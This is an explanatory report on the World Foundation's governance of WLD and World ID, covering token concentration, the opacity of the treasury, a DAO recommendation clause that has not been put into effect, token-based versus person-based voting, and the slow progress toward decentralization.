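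The 90% figure probably overstates how concentrated WLD ownership is. An exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens in one wallet, and a blockchain contract that holds tokens for many users can also count as a single address. The figure could also understate concentration, because one investor can spread tokens over several wallets. Crypto Risk Metrics notes that, in general, a public address doesn't necessarily belong to one identifiable person or entity, so nobody can determine from the blockchain alone how much influence each holder has.

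The Foundation's undistributed tokens matter more for control than the 90%. The prospectus figure leaves out most of these tokens because they are outside the circulating supply.

### What outsiders can see of the treasury

Anyone can follow WLD on the blockchain, which makes the Foundation's sales harder to hide. Particle News' *World Foundation Raises $65 Million in WLD OTC Sales With Partial Lockup* reports that World Assets settled the March 2026 sales through a designated shared wallet. Anyone who knows the wallet's address can see tokens leave it.

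The dollars are much harder to follow than the tokens, because the blockchain doesn't show where the money goes after World Assets sells tokens for it. Cayman law does not require the Foundation to publish accounts, and the Foundation's announcements of the sales describe the intended uses in broad categories. Outsiders can't tell from these how much the Foundation spends on salaries, grants or Orbs, or what share of the proceeds goes to TFH.

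The Eightco purchase is an exception, and it is public in such detail only because Eightco is listed in the United States. The purchase also shows why a list of intended uses is a poor substitute for accounts. The Foundation had said it would use the $135 million from May 2025 to expand the network. The Schedule 13D doesn't establish whether the $24 million for the Eightco shares came out of that money, but if it did, 18% of the $135 million went into the stock of a company that buys WLD.

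## How is control meant to pass to users, and how far has that gone?

The plan is for the World Foundation to eventually have a limited role, while people who hold World IDs and WLD steer the protocol. The Foundation's governing documents provide for this through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which can send recommendations to the board. But there is no public sign that the Foundation has recognized a DAO, and neither a World ID nor WLD seems to give anyone a vote on how the Foundation runs the protocol.

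An early Worldcoin post on decentralization listed three next steps for governance: a transfer of intellectual property to the Foundation, a grants programme and an "initial DAO setup". Tools for Humanity transferred the intellectual property before the July 2023 launch, and the grants programme opened that December, but the DAO has not yet been set up.

The governance chapter of the 2023 white paper, which WorldDAO reproduces, sets out a longer plan in six parts, roughly in order:

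| Part of the plan | What it involves | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation setup | A non-profit steward for the protocol | Complete since October 2022 |
| Transfer to the Foundation | Treasury, Orb patents, data role, permission to add Orbs | Mostly complete, but TFH is the data controller for its own Orbs |
| Support for development | Grants, improvement proposals, more Orb makers | Grants available; two draft proposals for World Chain; no known second Orb maker |
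| Initial community | Open code, discussion channels, a forum, regular calls | Open code and discussion channels exist |
| Decisions by the community | Recommendations to the board | A clause in the founding documents, but no known DAO |
| Full handover | Research into voting methods, then a transfer of control | No date |

The WorldDAO site reproduces a chapter that describes community governance as "still in its earliest stages", so the site isn't evidence of a working DAO, despite its name.

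### What the founding documents promise

According to the World Foundation's website, the DAO can make recommendations to the board "through a prescribed process", and the board must then use its "best efforts" to carry them out, subject to the directors' fiduciary duties and the law.

This promise is fairly strong, because the board has to try to carry out recommendations rather than just consider them. But the exception for fiduciary duties is broad. Directors owe these duties of loyalty and good faith to the Foundation, not to the voters, so a director who honestly believes that a popular proposal would harm the Foundation may refuse it, and perhaps has to.

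The website doesn't explain what counts as a DAO, who may make a proposal, how many people must vote or who can change the clause. Those details should be in the articles, and they determine how much power the promise gives users. Millions of users can't send the board a recommendation unless some organization counts their votes, and someone has to decide which organization that is. If the articles leave that decision to the directors, the directors can avoid receiving a binding recommendation by not recognizing any DAO.

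Some of the rules could also be outside the articles, because the Cayman Islands Act lets a foundation company have bylaws, which aren't part of its constitution. If the "prescribed process" is in the bylaws, limits on amending the constitution might not protect that process.

The "best efforts" clause appears to have stayed in place when the Foundation restated its articles. Biometric Update quoted the wording in October 2024, about four months before the Foundation filed the restated articles, and it remained on the website afterwards. Whether the board could delete the clause by itself depends on the articles.

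Cayman foundations can give their directors that kind of power. Jito's *Amended and Restated Memorandum of Association*, the founding document of another crypto project's foundation, generally lets a majority of directors change the constitution if they notify token holders. But it lets token holders decide who receives any surplus assets if the foundation closes. The World Foundation's public summary mentions no similar right for holders of WLD or World IDs.

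### Following one proposal through the process

Suppose new users receive 10 WLD each, and a group of World ID holders wants to cut this to 5 so that the tokens last longer. The numbers are invented, but the proposal would have to go through something like the following steps:

1. The group finds a DAO that the Foundation recognizes and submits the proposal. Today it would probably get no further than this.
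2. The DAO holds a vote under its own rules on who may take part and how large a majority it needs. If it breaks the prescribed process, for example by giving too little notice, the board can lawfully reject the result.
3. The directors check the recommendation against their duties and the law. Smaller grants save tokens, so the directors could hardly refuse on the grounds that the Foundation might run out of money. They could argue that smaller grants would slow sign-ups and so damage the network. They could also refuse if the Foundation had made a binding promise to pay some users the full 10 WLD.
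4. The board instructs World Assets, which distributes the tokens. World Assets can't resist, because the Foundation is its sole director.
5. Engineers change the software that pays the grants. If users claim them through World App, TFH has to cooperate. "Best efforts" obliges the board to try, so it might not be in breach if a supplier caused a long delay.

The directors have the most discretion in the third step. If they refused, the DAO and its members could probably do little except complain in public, unless the Foundation's constitution gives the DAO or its members the right to enforce the clause.

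A proposal to pay TFH less would be a harder test of the board. Schwartz (2023), in *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization*, reported that two of the Foundation's three directors at the time had been early TFH employees, but didn't name them. The board now has four members, and the article doesn't show how many of them were early TFH employees. Users have good reason to ask before they rely on the board to judge such a proposal.

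### One vote per token or one vote per person?

The Foundation hasn't decided who would vote. In the white paper, the project says World ID "naturally supports" one vote per person, while most blockchain projects give one vote per token. But it plans to ask for proposals on how token holders and World ID holders should share power.

Token voting could give insiders a much larger share of the votes than their 25% of the tokens, because the Foundation presumably wouldn't vote with the 4 billion or more tokens it hasn't distributed. That would leave at most 6 billion that could vote. If insiders had kept all 2.5 billion of theirs and could vote with locked tokens, they would have at least 42% of the votes. Acting together, they would win any vote in which less than about 70% of the other tokens took part.

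This is close to a worst case, since insiders have probably sold some tokens and needn't agree. But large buyers would also have a lot of influence. If a typical user held 50 WLD, about 6 million users would have to vote the same way to match Eightco's 302 million. Exchanges might also be able to vote with the tokens they hold for customers, unless the rules prevented it.

Defenders of token voting usually argue that people with more money in a project have more reason to vote carefully. This argument is reasonable for decisions about the token's price or supply, but much weaker for decisions about iris data, where someone with no tokens can have as much at stake as a venture capital firm.

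With one vote per person, Eightco would have no vote, and an investor with a billion tokens would have the same vote as someone with none. The Next Web's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale as proof-of-human demand accelerates* (2026) reports that more than 39 million people have joined the network and that Orbs have verified more than 18 million of them. The Foundation would have to decide whether the other 21 million or so could vote. If it let them vote without another reliable check for duplicates, one person might vote many times.

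Low turnout would be a problem under either system. The project admits in the white paper that many governance decisions "notoriously lack engagement". If 1% of Orb-verified people voted, 180,000 people would decide for 18 million. A minimum turnout requirement would prevent this, but if it were too high, hardly any proposals would pass.

Low turnout also makes it cheaper to buy an election. An Orb can check that a person hasn't signed up before, but not who is using that person's World ID years later or whether someone paid for the vote. In the 1% example, a buyer who rented slightly more than 180,000 unused World IDs at a hypothetical $20 each could outvote everyone else for about $3.6 million. The undistributed tokens were worth roughly $1.5 billion at July 2026 prices, so a buyer would have a strong incentive to try. Organizing so many people in secret would be difficult, but the risk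 is a good reason to let the board block some results. The exception for fiduciary duties would allow the directors to stop a bought vote from emptying the treasury.

Person-based voting also gives power to whoever decides where people can get verified. The Foundation controls permission to add Orbs, so it would help choose the electorate that is supposed to direct it. It could change who can vote by sending more Orbs to one country than another, without openly excluding anyone. TFH also has a say, as the main and perhaps only manufacturer of Orbs, and so do governments. Spain, for example, ordered the project to stop scanning irises in 2024, and people who live under such an order can't easily join the electorate.

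World ID version four may make voting less dependent on Orbs. According to The Next Web, it will let outside developers add their own credentials. If some of these could prove that a person is unique, people could qualify to vote without an Orb. But somebody would have to decide which credentials were sufficient proof, and that choice would also affect who could vote.

### What exists today

In a December 2025 filing for WLD's listing on Kraken, Crypto Risk Metrics reported that the project had announced governance functions for the token but had not activated them. This is the company's account rather than the Foundation's, and it reflects the project's white paper as of 30 October 2025. The Foundation doesn't appear to have announced a working voting system since then. The filing limits the use of WLD to governance and transfers, so for now holders can only transfer it.

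The project said in its 2023 white paper that "Worldcoin Improvement Proposals" would open "soon". The same initials, WIP, are now used for a narrower process, which handles technical proposals for the project's blockchain, World Chain. Its index lists two proposals, dated 27 March and 21 April 2026, and both are drafts. The first concerns how accounts on the chain work with World ID, and the second concerns how to account for subsidies linked to World ID.

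Anyone can suggest a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A maintainer reviews the draft and gives it a number, other people comment, and the proposal becomes final if nobody raises a substantial objection during a last review period. Users and token holders don't vote. This is a normal way to set technical standards, and Ethereum's process is similar. But the rules require "community consensus" for changes to the process itself without defining who belongs to the community. Even a final proposal doesn't change the chain until the people who hold the chain's upgrade keys act on it.

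Grants have grown much faster than governance. ForkLog's *Worldcoin launches $5 million grant programme* (2023) reports that the first programme had 2 million WLD, then worth about $4.8 million. The Foundation announced a fund of 50 million WLD in October 2024. Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Launches Continuous Program to Support Innovation in Digital Economy* (2025) describes a later change that lets people apply at any time instead of waiting for a funding round. Grants can help outside developers build parts of the system, which would make the Foundation less dependent on TFH, but they don't give anyone a say over the rest of the treasury.

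The Foundation has more experience of token voting in another project than in its own. World Chain runs on software from Optimism, a blockchain network whose token holders vote through delegates. The Foundation stood for a seat on Optimism's security council, and its *Security Council Member Self-Nomination* describes it as "maintaining and operating World Chain". It needed support from delegates before the nomination could go to a vote, and it accepted that a later proposal could remove it from the council. It also named three of its staff as voting delegates in Optimism. The Foundation has announced no similar way for WLD or World ID holders to elect or remove its own directors.

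### Is the slow pace justified?

The project defends its caution in the white paper by arguing that democratic decisions can be slow and expensive, which is fine for something like amending a constitution but can keep a young network from adapting. It also says that handing everything to the community without a well-vetted plan would be "itself a failure mode". It therefore wants experts to study voting methods, and wants to test them, before it transfers "meaningful control".

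This seems right but incomplete. If the Foundation introduced a bad voting system and followed its results, voters could give away billions of tokens that nobody could get back, whereas the Foundation can still fix a system that arrives late.

But the argument depends on the Foundation running tests, and it doesn't appear to have held even a trial vote. For a small trial, the Foundation could let World ID holders allocate 1% of the 50 million WLD grant fund, a share worth about $185,000 at July 2026 prices. Losing all of it would hardly matter, and the Foundation would learn how many people vote and might find out whether anyone tries to buy their votes.

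The lack of dates is harder to defend. Blania told Schwartz in December 2023 that the project would not release a timeline because the people involved define decentralization differently. The white paper makes a similar point in WorldDAO's *Advancing Decentralization*, calling decentralization a "non-binary and nebulous term". That may be a good reason not to set a date for full decentralization, but the Foundation could still promise to publish draft voting rules by a certain month or hold one advisory vote within a year.

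*How to Exit to Community* (2026), a University of Colorado Boulder guide based on 14 attempts at decentralization, concludes that most blockchain projects promised to decentralize and few did. World's record is therefore fairly typical, but the finding is also a reason to give little weight to a promise without milestones. The guide includes benchmarks for measuring progress, so the Foundation could set milestones without first settling what decentralization means.

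Waiting could help users under token voting, because insiders' share of the votes would fall towards 25% as the Foundation distributed the community's tokens. There is less reason to wait under one vote per person. Orb-verified people already number about nine times the two million World IDs that existed when the project published the white paper, and a trial would need only a small fraction of them.

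The board also still spends the treasury that users are eventually supposed to direct. No community vote decided the price, the buyers or the use of the money in its three large token sales. Nothing in the published plan requires the board to hand over control before July 2038, when whoever governs the protocol can start creating new tokens.
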